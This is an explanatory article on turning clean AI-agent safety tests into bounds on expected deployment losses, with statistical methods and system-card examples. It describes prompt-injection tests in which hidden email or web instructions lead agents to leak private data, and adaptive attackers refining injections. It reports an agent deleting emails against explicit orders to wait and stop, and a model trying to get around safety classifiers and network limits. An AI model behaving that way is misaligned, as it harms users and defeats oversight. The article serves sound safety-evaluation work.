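# Estimating expected losses at deployment scale from safety tests of AI agents

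## Why a clean test does not by itself give the expected loss

An AI agent is software built around a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, editing files and making payments. Before releasing an agent, a developer usually runs a safety test, in which testers give it a limited number of tasks and count how often it does something harmful. Estimating expected losses means using that count to estimate how much harm, in money or some other unit, the operator should expect over a year of deployment, where the same agent may run millions of times. Most of the tools for doing this are older than AI agents and come from fields such as medical statistics and credit risk.

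In this invented example, a company sells an agent that reads its customers' email, summarises it and sends replies. The company tests the agent in 1,000 trials, each a single run of the agent on one test task. Every trial contains a prompt injection, a malicious instruction that an attacker has hidden in content the agent reads, in this case an email. A breach is a harmful action that the test counts as a failure, such as forwarding a customer's passport number to a stranger. The agent commits no breaches in the 1,000 trials, so the test is clean. The company expects the agent to do 2 million tasks a year and estimates the loss from one breach at $50,000.

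A clean test puts an upper limit on the breach rate, the probability of a breach in one trial, but does not show that the rate is zero. At 95% confidence the rate is below about 0.3%, because an agent with a higher rate would pass such a test less than one time in twenty. It would be hasty to multiply 0.3% by 2 million tasks to get 6,000 breaches a year, then multiply by $50,000 per breach and report an expected annual loss of $300 million.

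The problem with the 2 million figure is that every trial contained an attack, while most real email does not. If one task in 10,000 contains an attack (this share is called the attack prevalence), the agent encounters 200 attacks a year, and the same test result leads to a very different answer.

| | Every task contains an attack | One task in 10,000 contains an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks per year | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
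| Tasks with an attack | 2,000,000 | 200 |
| Upper bound on the breach rate | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Breaches per year, at most | 6,000 | 0.6 |
| Expected loss per year, at most | $300 million | $30,000 |

The agent and the test are the same in both columns, so the whole factor of 10,000 comes from a number the company did not measure in its test.

Both results are upper limits, not forecasts. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for linking test evidence to deployment decisions, states that "a bound is not a measurement". If the true breach rate were one in 10,000 attacks, the company would get a clean test about 90% of the time, and 200 attacks a year would cost it $1,000 on average. If the rate were one in 100,000, it would get a clean test 99% of the time, and the average cost would be $100 a year. A clean test of this size is therefore only weak evidence for the lower rate over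 the higher one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a clean run of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at a true harm rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%. A ratio of 1 would mean the clean run was no evidence for either rate over the other.

The ceiling also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. If real attackers write better emails than the testers did, the true rate may be well above 0.3%.

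### The loss chain

The calculation above has three links:

expected loss = number of exposures × probability of a breach per exposure × severity

An exposure is one occasion in deployment on which a breach could occur, and the analyst has to count it in the same unit as the trial. The company's trials were tasks with an attack in them, so its exposures are too. One in 10,000 of its 2 million tasks contains an attack, which gives 200 exposures. The hurried analyst instead multiplied the breach rate per attacked task by the number of all tasks. Severity is the loss from one breach. The expected loss is the average loss over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Similarly, an expected 0.6 breaches a year means that the company would see about six over ten such years.

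Other versions divide the chain differently. Srivastava separates the failure from the harm because a safeguard may stop a failure before it causes harm. For example, the agent tries to forward the passport number, and a filter on outgoing mail blocks it. The three-link version omits this step, so an analyst who uses it has to average the severity over all breaches, including those that cause no loss. Srivastava presents the formula as true by definition and does not claim that it has any record as a forecasting model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts banks' formula for credit losses. It multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", the number of records, accounts or dollars that the action can reach. The blast radius should include permissions that the agent holds but does not normally use,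 since an attacker may activate them.

The safety test measures only the middle link, the rate at which attacks succeed. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a real test much like the invented one. The agent receives a made-up conversation in which the user has mentioned private details, such as a passport or social security number. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the private details to the attacker's address, and fails if the agent only summarises the email. Repeating the test over many conversations gives a success rate per malicious email. This rate doesn't measure how many emails in a real inbox are malicious, or how much loss a leaked passport number causes.

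Even the middle link depends on more than the model. Kaur points out that the rate a tester observes depends on the model, the way the tester tries to provoke harm, the scoring rule, the kind of attacker the tester assumes and the sampling, so changing any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, for example, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing injections. Compliance with the injections peaked at 8%, for smaller models that read the page as plain text, and dropped to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

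The same study might supply a figure for prevalence. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases, checked the matches, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. If the email agent met attacks at that rate, it would face about 16 a year, and the ceiling on its expected loss would fall from $30,000 to roughly $2,400.

That would be unreliable, though. An injection on a web page reaches only the agents that visit the page, whereas anyone who knows an email address can send an attack straight to it. The search relied on a list of phrases, so it would miss injections worded differently. It also counted instructions meant only to protect content or detect bots, which are hardly attacks on the user. Prevalence also changes over time. In repeated scans of the public web, Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026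 than in November 2025, although most of the injections it saw were still pranks, experiments or attempts at search promotion.

The estimate of severity also comes from outside the test, from contracts, fines, customers' losses and the cost of past incidents. So a company can double the size of its safety test and learn nothing more about two of the three links.

### Repeated attempts and attackers who adapt

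Multiplying a rate by a count is safest when the exposures are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each has the same breach rate and none affects another. Unlike rolls of a die, attacks on an inbox often don't meet these conditions, because they come from a person with a goal.

An attempt is one try by an attacker against one target. A campaign is all the attempts that one attacker makes towards one goal. An attacker who sends forty versions of a malicious email to the same finance director makes forty attempts in one campaign, and only one of them needs to work. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) states that a clean test is evidence about single attempts, while a statement about deployment risk concerns the whole campaign. If the company's figure of 200 attacks a year counts campaigns of forty emails each, the agent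 faces 8,000 attempts, and the ceiling of 0.6 breaches no longer holds.

An adaptive attacker changes each attempt in light of earlier results. In one of Google's testing methods, an attacking model proposes an injection, receives a score for how likely the attack was to succeed, and keeps rewriting the injection until it works. The fortieth email from such an attacker is more likely to succeed than the first, so the breach rate changes over the course of the attack. A test of 1,000 emails written in advance does not sample those later attempts. Defenders adapt as well, which is why Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, treats prompt injection as an ongoing problem. A breach rate measured in spring may be out of date by autumn because both the attacks and the agent may have changed.

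### Accidental breaches and breaches that an attacker causes

The breaches described so far all involved an attacker, but agents also do harm in ordinary use. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act without her approval, but it began deleting emails. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, Yue twice ordered it to stop, then had to run to the computer to kill the program.

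The likely cause was the size of the inbox. Its contents filled the agent's working memory, and to make room the software compressed the earlier part of the session, including the instruction to wait. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists hundreds of lost emails and classes the case as actual harm in *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Yue had first tried the agent on a test inbox, where it worked well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. This was roughly a clean test, but the test inbox did not trigger the failure.

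The chain has to be calculated separately for accidental breaches, because any task can go wrong by accident. The email company has about 2 million exposures a year to accidents, compared with 200 to attacks. An accidental breach rate of one in a million tasks would mean two breaches a year. At the same $50,000 each, they would cost $100,000, more than three times the ceiling for attacks.

The company's test is a poor guide to accidents, since none of its trials was an ordinary task. If the company assumes that an agent does at least as much harm under attack as on an ordinary task, it can apply the 0.3% bound to all 2 million tasks, which puts the ceiling on expected losses from accidents at $300 million. The hurried analyst's figure is therefore roughly what this test can support about accidents, while the $30,000 figure covers only attacks.

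The two kinds of breach also behave differently over time. An accident rate tends to hold steady while the agent and its tasks stay the same, so a record of past use is a fair guide to it. Attackers choose when to attack and work to make past rates useless. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* notes this difficulty in its comparison with credit risk. Srivastava adds that the number of attacks depends on the system itself. An agent that gains the power to make payments becomes a more attractive target, so its prevalence figure goes out of date even if its breach rate does not.

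### What the decision-maker wants to know

"How risky is it?" can mean at least three things, and the same inputs give a different answer to each.

Someone who sets a price or a budget usually wants to know the average number of breaches a year and their average total cost. The figures for attacks on the email agent, 0.6 breaches and $30,000 a year, are only upper limits on those averages.

Someone responsible for preventing a harm that must never happen will care more about the chance of at least one breach. With 200 independent attacks a year and a breach rate of 0.3%, that chance is about 45%, which sounds worse than the 0.6 expected breaches calculated from the same numbers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, focus on this question because a single failure can be catastrophic when the stakes are high. They observe that test sets hold hundreds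 or thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, so failures absent from testing can appear in deployment, even when both sets of queries come from the same source. An agent that breaches once in 100,000 attacks will nearly always pass a test of 1,000 trials, but it will breach about 20 times in 2 million attacks.

A board or an insurer may ask instead how much the company could lose in a bad year. If the attacks are independent, the email agent at its ceiling would suffer three or more breaches in roughly one year out of 43, for a loss of at least $150,000. If breaches come in clusters, because an injection that works on one inbox works on many, the company might have 99 years with no breaches and one year with 60. That one year would cost $3 million, even though the average is still 0.6 breaches a year and the expected annual loss is still $30,000.

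Averages add up whether or not the events are independent, as Srivastava notes, but dependence matters for everything beyond the average. Srivastava therefore asks for a separate figure, the stressed loss, which is the loss in a severe but plausible scenario that the analyst describes but need not assign a probability. For the email agent, the scenario might be a single injection that defeats every copy of the agent before anyone notices. If all 200 of the year's attacks succeeded, the company would lose $10 million.

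## Compute an upper bound on the breach rate

The 0.3% ceiling on the email agent's breach rate comes from a short calculation. If the trials are i.i.d. with a breach rate of p, the agent gets through one trial without a breach with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the breach rate at which the chance of a clean test has fallen to exactly 5%:

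(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 trials the bound is 0.299%.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The rule of three always overestimates the exact bound, and the error is large for very small tests. In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) had agents reconfigure an emulated computer network and checked whether the agents damaged other customers' services. They recommend using the rule of three to decide how many runs to make, but their pilot experiments had only 20, 6 or 4 runs for each type of interface, and they saw no damage in any run. The rule gives a bound of 15% for 20 clean runs, where the exact bound is 13.9%, and 75% for 4 clean runs, where the exact bound is 53%.

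Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, gave the general method for setting limits on a proportion. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made the rule of three well known in a 1983 article for doctors, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell the article's main example. A contrast agent long used by radiologists causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one causes none in its first 167. The upper bound for the new agent is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, later urged surgeons to remember the rule when reading about an operation with no complications.

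Other confidence levels change only the constant, which is 2.30 at 90% confidence, 4.61 at 99% and 6.91 at 99.9%. The email company could therefore be 99.9% confident that the breach rate is at most 0.69%. Many statistical programs report a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end. Its upper limit after a clean test is 3.69/n, or 0.37% for the email agent.

### When the test finds breaches

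The same reasoning works when the agent commits k breaches in n trials. The 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the breach rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer breaches is 5%. A spreadsheet can calculate it as the 95th percentile of Beta(k + 1, n − k), where Beta is a standard probability distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the bound in this beta form to certify automated controllers whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect.

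When breaches are rare, the Poisson distribution gives nearly the same bound with less work. The analyst looks up a constant that depends only on k and divides it by n. The constants below come from the table *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, and the percentages are exact Clopper-Pearson bounds.

| Breaches | Poisson constant | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
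| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.0% | 0.30% | 0.030% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4.7% | 0.47% | 0.047% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 6.2% | 0.63% | 0.063% |
| 3 | 7.75 | 7.6% | 0.77% | 0.078% |

Observing one breach in 1,000 trials instead of none raises the upper bound only from 0.30% to 0.47%.

Kaur applies the exact method to a figure from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a language model released in 2023. Four of 328 test prompts produced a response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. The two-sided 95% interval for the share of such prompts runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. The Poisson shortcut gives an upper end of 10.24/328, or 3.12%.

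The usual textbook formula adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed rate. It fails after a test with no breaches, because the observed rate and the estimated standard error are both zero, so the upper bound is zero too. GS and colleagues reject such formulas for safety work because they are unreliable near 0% and 100%.

### What 95% confidence means

Clopper and Pearson defined their limits so that, over many samples, the true proportion lies within them in a stated percentage of cases. The 95% is therefore how often the method produces correct limits, not the probability that this particular agent's breach rate is below 0.3%.

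If 1,000 agents each have a true breach rate of 0.5% and each is tested in 1,000 trials, about 7 will have no breaches and a bound of 0.30%, and about 33 will have one breach and a bound of 0.47%. Those 40 bounds are too low and the other 960 are high enough, so the method is wrong 4% of the time, within its 5% limit. But anyone who looks only at the tests with no breaches will see only bounds that are too low.

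*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports that a high proportion of people overstate how certain it is that a confidence interval contains the true value. Hanley, who helped to popularise the rule of three in 1983, writes in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimates that Require Less Small Print* (2026) that he still finds such mistakes, although confidence intervals have been taught for nearly a century.

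The Clopper-Pearson method gives an upper bound that holds at least 95% of the time, and often more. Some regulators insist on exact methods because of this guarantee, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013). With 1,000 trials, the smallest upper bound the method can give is 0.299%, so the bound always holds for an agent whose true rate is below that. However, the bound is often higher than it needs to be. The guarantee also depends on the trials being independent, and near-copies of one attack are not independent.

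GS and colleagues stress that confidence is also separate from the risk a company will accept. If the email company will deploy only an agent with a breach rate below 0.1%, its test is too small, because 1,000 trials without a breach support that bound at only 63% confidence.

### Bayesian estimates after a clean test

Bayesian statistics can give the probability that the breach rate is below 0.3%, but it needs a prior, a distribution for what the analyst believed about the rate before the test. The usual prior is a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which carries the same weight as *a* breaches in *a* + *b* earlier trials. After *n* trials without a breach, it becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*), with a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

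The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Its mean after a clean test is 1/(n + 2). The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight near 0% and 100%, and its mean after a clean test is 0.5/(n + 1). Statisticians use both when they want the prior to have little influence. The third prior below is a made-up example for a company whose experience with similar agents suggests a rate of around 1%.

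| Prior | Mean before the test | Mean after 1,000 clean trials | 95th percentile after 1,000 clean trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.05% | 0.19% |
| Invented, Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 0.01% | 0.06% |

The same clean test gives average breach rates that differ by up to a factor of ten. At 200 attacks a year and $50,000 a breach, the expected annual loss would be about $10,000, $5,000 or $1,000, depending on the rate.

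A larger test does not settle the disagreement if it also finds no breaches. Clean trials increase the denominator of the mean but not the numerator, so for large n the mean is close to a/n, and a comes entirely from the prior. The uniform prior therefore gives about twice the Jeffreys estimate after 1,000 clean trials or a million. A single observed breach would cut that ratio to about 1.33.

Winkler and colleagues argue that neither standard prior is neutral, since each gives a 50% chance that the reaction rate is above 50%, which nobody would believe of a new contrast agent. They propose a prior with a mean of 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75%. This prior counts for only as much as data from 28 patients. After updating on the 167 patients without a reaction, the estimated rate has a mean of 0.022% and a 95th percentile of 0.11%, about one-sixteenth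 of the rule-of-three bound. When they kept the prior mean at 0.15% and varied the prior's weight from 1 patient to 5,000, the updated 95th percentile never rose above 0.4%.

Most of that improvement comes from assuming that the new agent resembles the old one. Doctors may have good grounds for this, but a developer whose AI agent has just gained new tools has weaker grounds. Readers can learn very little from a Bayesian figure reported without its prior.

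Winkler and colleagues also show that a bound that looks cautious can mislead. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 negative results. Using the rule-of-three upper bound as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using the mean of a reasonable prior updated on the same results gave a 5.3% chance, because the estimated false-positive rate was lower. Similarly, if a monitor raises an alarm when an agent misbehaves, using an upper bound on its false-alarm rate could make a real alarm easier to dismiss.

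In other calculations, combining bounds can make the result too cautious. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several rule-of-three figures gives a result more pessimistic than the 5% level implies. Suppose the agent and a mail filter each complete a separate test of 1,000 trials with no failures, and the company multiplies the two bounds. With uniform priors, the chance that the product of the true rates exceeds the product of the bounds is about 0.8%.

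### Choose the number of trials in advance

By the same formula, testers need ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) trials without a breach, or roughly 3/p, to show with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below a target p. That is 299 trials for a target of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test suites for language models that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, so a run without a breach gives an upper bound of 0.14%.

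In a test of the minimum size, an agent fails if it commits a single breach, so many agents with true rates below the target will fail. An agent with a true rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% target, would complete 2,995 trials without a breach only 22% of the time. The testers can decide beforehand to allow up to three breaches, but they would then need about 7,750 trials. The same agent would pass this longer test 46% of the time, and an agent with a true rate of 0.01% would pass 99% of the time, up from 74%.

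### Stopping, retesting and choosing what to report

The 5% error rate holds only if the testers fix the number of trials and the rule for passing before they start. Suppose they plan 1,000 trials, want a bound below 0.3%, and see one breach. They continue to about 1,580 trials, where a single breach still gives a bound below 0.3%. After a second breach they continue to 2,100, and after a third to 2,585. An agent with a true rate of 0.3% will pass at one of these four points about 11% of the time, and if the testers never give up, it will eventually pass. Stopping early at a breach doesn't raise the error rate if only 1,000 trials without a breach count as a pass, because the agent has already failed.

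Testers who want to check results as they go can use an anytime-valid bound, which holds at every number of trials at once. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies this standard to a bound on kinds of failure that testers have not yet seen. In 1,000 simulated evaluations of 3,000 sessions each, it counts a bound as successful only if the bound has stayed above the true value at every step so far.

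The freedom to stop at any time can be expensive. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) adds this margin to the observed failure rate, where δ is the permitted chance of error:

margin = √( ln(2 log₂(2n) / δ) / (2n) )

With δ at 5%, the bound after 1,000 clean trials is 5.5%, about 18 times the rule-of-three figure, and lowering it to 0.3% takes about 370,000 clean trials. The bound is this loose because the formula has to work for failure rates of any size and doesn't tighten when failures are rare. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of times the testers check the results, gives a tighter bound. Checking after each of 1,000 trials gives a bound of about 1%, and five planned checks give 0.46%.

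A Bayesian estimate depends only on the prior and the counts, so the decision to stop a test does not change it, but the test can still stop too early for the estimate to be useful. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that ends a test once the interval around the score is narrow enough. In nine experiments, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials. When the estimated rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the width of the interval by five to avoid stopping before a rare event has had time to appear. None of the nine experiments had a rate low enough to trigger this safeguard, and Pilditch checked it separately. In a simplified version with a uniform prior, a 97% interval and a permitted width of five percentage points, a test with no breaches would stop after about 80 trials without the safeguard and about 420 with it.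 Even 420 trials with no breaches only bound the breach rate at 0.7%.

A company can also err by computing the bound from a test it has already used to repair its agent. Say the email agent commits three breaches in 1,000 trials, for a bound of 0.77%. The developers block the three emails responsible, run the same 1,000 trials again and record no breaches. They cannot claim a bound of 0.3%, because the repair guaranteed that result whether or not it would stop any other email that causes a breach.

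*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng et al., 2026) measured a similar effect in systems that improve themselves. A language model proposed up to eight changes at a time to a program that classifies forest cover, and the system kept changes that scored better on a fixed set of examples. After 200 rounds, up to 20.7% of the changes that some selection methods had accepted were not real improvements. Some had scored better than the other proposals by chance, some had passed because the system ran so many tests, and others fit the examples because earlier results had revealed information about them. Ordinary corrections for multiple tests account for the first two causes, but they assume that each change was designed without knowledge of the test data.

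Sun and colleagues cut the share of false improvements to zero by telling the model only whether the system had accepted a change. They also divided the permitted error among all possible sequences of decisions. With one candidate per round and a total error of 5%, the first comparison is allowed an error of 1.25%, while a comparison in round five after one accepted change is allowed about 0.007%. Reusing a test therefore requires much stronger evidence in later rounds.

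For a safety test, it is usually simpler to write new trials after each repair, but repeated testing still increases the chance of getting a clean result by luck. If ten repairs all fail to lower a true breach rate of 0.3%, and each is followed by a new test of 1,000 trials, there is a 40% chance that at least one test will show no breaches. Dividing the 5% error probability by ten corrects for this and raises the upper bound after a clean test to 0.53%.

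The same arithmetic applies to a company that tests 20 categories of harm and advertises the best result. If every category has a true breach rate of 0.3%, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show no breaches. For the bounds to hold in all 20 categories at once, the upper bound for each category with no breaches must rise from 0.30% to 0.60%. For their own certificates, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues similarly require anyone who chooses the number of trials or the passing rule after seeing results to recalculate the error rate.

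### How much evidence a clean test provides

An upper bound rules out high breach rates, but a company may also want to know whether its agent is safer than some alternative. Kaur measures this with the likelihood ratio, the chance of a clean test at a higher rate p divided by its chance at a lower rate rp:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

The odds in favour of the higher rate after the test equal the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. Kaur usually sets r at 0.5, because claims of a halved risk are common in safety reports. Testers need about −ln τ / (p(1 − r)) clean trials to reduce the ratio to a chosen value τ.

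| Higher rate | Trials to halve the odds | Trials to cut the odds tenfold | Trials to cut the odds a hundredfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur derives τ from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. A regulator who starts from even odds that a deployment is unsafe, and considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a needless delay, should ask for a hundredfold cut in those odds.

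If testers can afford at most 100,000 trials, a test with no breaches cannot halve the odds that the higher rate is the true one when that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for harms rarer than that, the field should stop asking for larger tests and look for other kinds of evidence.

The boundary assumes independent trials and a fixed scoring rule, and the figure of 1.4 in 100,000 is for prompts written in advance. A stricter scoring rule that also counts borderline responses as harmful can raise a category's measured rate above the boundary. The boundary rises to 4.6 in 100,000 if the analyst asks for a tenfold cut in the odds, and falls to 0.7 in 100,000 if the comparison is with an agent that never causes harm. Below the boundary, 100,000 trials with no harmful responses still support an upper bound of 3 in 100,000.

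Kaur also compares a clean test with a test that finds exactly one breach. The two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)), which is 0.13% for 520 prompts and 0.07% for the email company's 1,000 trials. Below that rate, the single breach is stronger evidence. For example, if the higher rate is 0.001%, one breach in 520 prompts nearly doubles the odds in favour of that rate, while a clean test lowers them by about 0.3%.

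Above the crossing rate, a clean test is stronger evidence than a test with one breach. This is only limited reassurance, because once the higher rate is more than twice the crossing rate, even a test with one breach favours the lower rate. At 1%, for example, 520 prompts should produce about five breaches, so one is fewer than expected. Kaur's two worked examples use higher rates of 1% and 0.5%, both more than twice the crossing rate. With 520 prompts, a clean test outweighs a breach that counts against the agent only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

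## Check that the test's trials match real exposures

All these bounds assume that the trials are independent and that each one resembles an exposure in deployment. Tests of real agents seldom meet either condition, and correcting for this often changes the bound much more than replacing an approximate bound with an exact one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a language model the AI company released in July, includes a test that shows the problem well. Anthropic ran the model as a web-browsing agent in 129 scenarios it had built, each a test environment with an injection in the pages or screenshots that the agent reads. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, supplied the attacks, and each scenario allowed 10 attempts. A program in each environment checked whether the attack had worked.

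With all safeguards off, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, in 11 of the 129 scenarios. No attempt succeeded when Anthropic turned on auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards, which scans incoming content for injected instructions and blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested in a headline that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers, though it noted that the zero success rate holds only with auto mode on.

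### Attempts or scenarios

The size of the bound depends on what the analyst counts as a trial.

| Unit | Number of clean trials | 95% upper bound | What the bound covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempt | 1,290 | 0.23% | The average attempt in these same 129 scenarios |
| Scenario | 129 | 2.3% | The chance that ten attempts in a new scenario of the same kind include a breach |

The 0.23% figure holds even if some scenarios are harder to defend than others, provided that the ten runs in a scenario do not affect one another. But it is an average over 129 scenarios that Anthropic made up, and no customer will deploy the agent in exactly those. For any single scenario, ten attempts without a breach only give an upper bound of 26% on the breach rate.

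The ten attempts in one scenario share a page, a task and a harmful goal, so they partly repeat each other, which statisticians call clustering. An agent that sees through the trick once will probably see through it again, so a customer who wants to know about new situations learns less from the tenth attempt than from the first attempt in a new scenario.

The choice of unit can also make a risk look too small. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is one response from the model, and a long task can take hundreds of them. If each task takes 200 completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion could affect up to 2% of tasks.

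### The effective sample size

A standard formula from survey statistics converts clustered trials into the number of independent trials that would carry about the same information:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of attempts, m is the number of attempts per scenario, and r is the correlation within scenarios. If r is 0, attempts in the same scenario are no more alike than attempts in different ones, so all 1,290 count as independent. If r is 1, all ten attempts in a scenario end the same way, so the test gives only 129 independent results.

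An analyst cannot estimate r from a clean test, because every attempt ended the same way. The value has to come from elsewhere, and the obvious source is the same test without safeguards. In that test, 3.70% of 1,290 attempts were breaches, or about 48, and they occurred in 11 scenarios. The published table doesn't show how the breaches were split among the 11, but the most even split possible is four breaches in each of seven scenarios and five in each of the other four. Any other split means more clustering, so this one gives the lowest possible r.

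Each scenario contains 45 pairs of attempts, which makes 5,805 pairs in all. Under the even split, both attempts succeed in 82 pairs, or 1.413%. If attempts in the same scenario were unrelated, the figure would be 3.72% squared, or 0.138%. Dividing the excess by the variance of a single attempt gives the correlation:

r = (0.01413 − 0.00138) / (0.0372 × 0.9628) = 0.36

That leaves about 307 effective trials and an upper bound of about 1%. The most uneven split has four scenarios in which all ten attempts succeed and seven with one or two successes each. This split gives an r of 0.83, about 152 effective trials and an upper bound of about 2%.

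The formula corrects the variance of an average, so applying it to a test in which no attack succeeded is an approximation. A rougher calculation gives a similar result. In the 11 scenarios where at least one attack worked, about 44% of attempts succeeded. If auto mode leaves at most 2.3% of scenarios open to attack, and the same share of attempts succeeds in those, then at most about 1% of all attempts succeed.

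The borrowed value of r is the weak point, because safeguards may change how breaches cluster as well as how many there are. If the scanner always misses one kind of injection and catches every other kind, the few remaining breaches would occur in every trial of the affected scenarios, r would be close to 1, and the right bound would be 2.3%. If auto mode instead fails occasionally and at random, r would be close to 0 and the bound would be 0.23%.

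Other rows of the same table show how much r can vary. Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, had 12 breaches spread over 9 scenarios without safeguards, which puts its r between 0.05 and 0.10. Applying that range to the same clean result would give a bound between 0.33% and 0.45%. There is no strong reason to think that Opus 5 with auto mode is more like Opus 5 without it than like Sonnet 5. The cautious choice is therefore to quote 2.3% for new scenarios and to give 1% as an estimate that depends on a borrowed r.

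Testers can avoid much of this problem by writing more scenarios. At an r of 0.36, raising the attempts per scenario from 10 to 100 would increase the effective sample only from 307 to 356. Running the original 1,290 attempts on 1,290 different scenarios would increase it to 1,290. If the email company made its 1,000 trials by writing ten variations of each of 100 emails, an r of 0.36 would raise its ceiling from 0.3% to about 1.25%.

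### The same test in later system cards

Anthropic repeated the browser test in its system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, and ran Opus 5 again for comparison.

| Opus 5 in the browser test | July 2026 | Later version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenarios | 129 | 110 |
| Successful attempts without safeguards | 3.70% | 2.09% |
| Scenarios breached without safeguards | 11 | 7 |
| Breaches with auto mode | 0 | 0 |
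| Lowest possible r | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Bound, counting attempts | 0.23% | 0.27% |
| Bound, using the lowest r | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Bound, counting scenarios | 2.3% | 2.7% |

Opus 5 was the same model in both tests, so the fall from 3.70% in July to 2.09% in the later test comes from changes to the scenarios and settings. Comparing the July figure for Opus 5 with the later figure of 2.64% for Fable 5.1 would make Fable 5.1 look safer, even though Opus 5 did slightly better on the later test.

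The later card also describes the attacks differently. In July Anthropic called the test adaptive, but the later version uses attacks that testers first developed against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and then applied to newer ones. Its bound therefore covers attacks that transfer between models. It is weaker evidence about attacks built against the current model, which need separate treatment.

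Auto mode does not stop every attack on every model. With auto mode on, one of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, in the July test, and one of 1,100 succeeded against Claude Fable 5 in the later version. The upper bound on the attack success rate for Fable 5 is therefore 0.43% if each attempt counts as a trial and 4.2% if each scenario does.

Claude Opus 5.5 followed on September 22. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. Where neither model had a breach, the tests are too small to show which one is more resistant.

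### Attacks that are present and that the agent reads

Anthropic selected its browser scenarios so that the agent always views the attack. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic likewise computed the success rate as a percentage of the attacks each model encountered. Both are conditional rates that give the chance of a breach once the agent has read an attack.

This is the right way to run a test, because a trial in which the agent never opens the malicious page is no evidence of resistance. If the agent had missed the attack in half of the 1,290 attempts, only 645 would count, and the bound for these scenarios would double to 0.46%. But the analyst then has to put the missing factors back before applying the bound to ordinary tasks:

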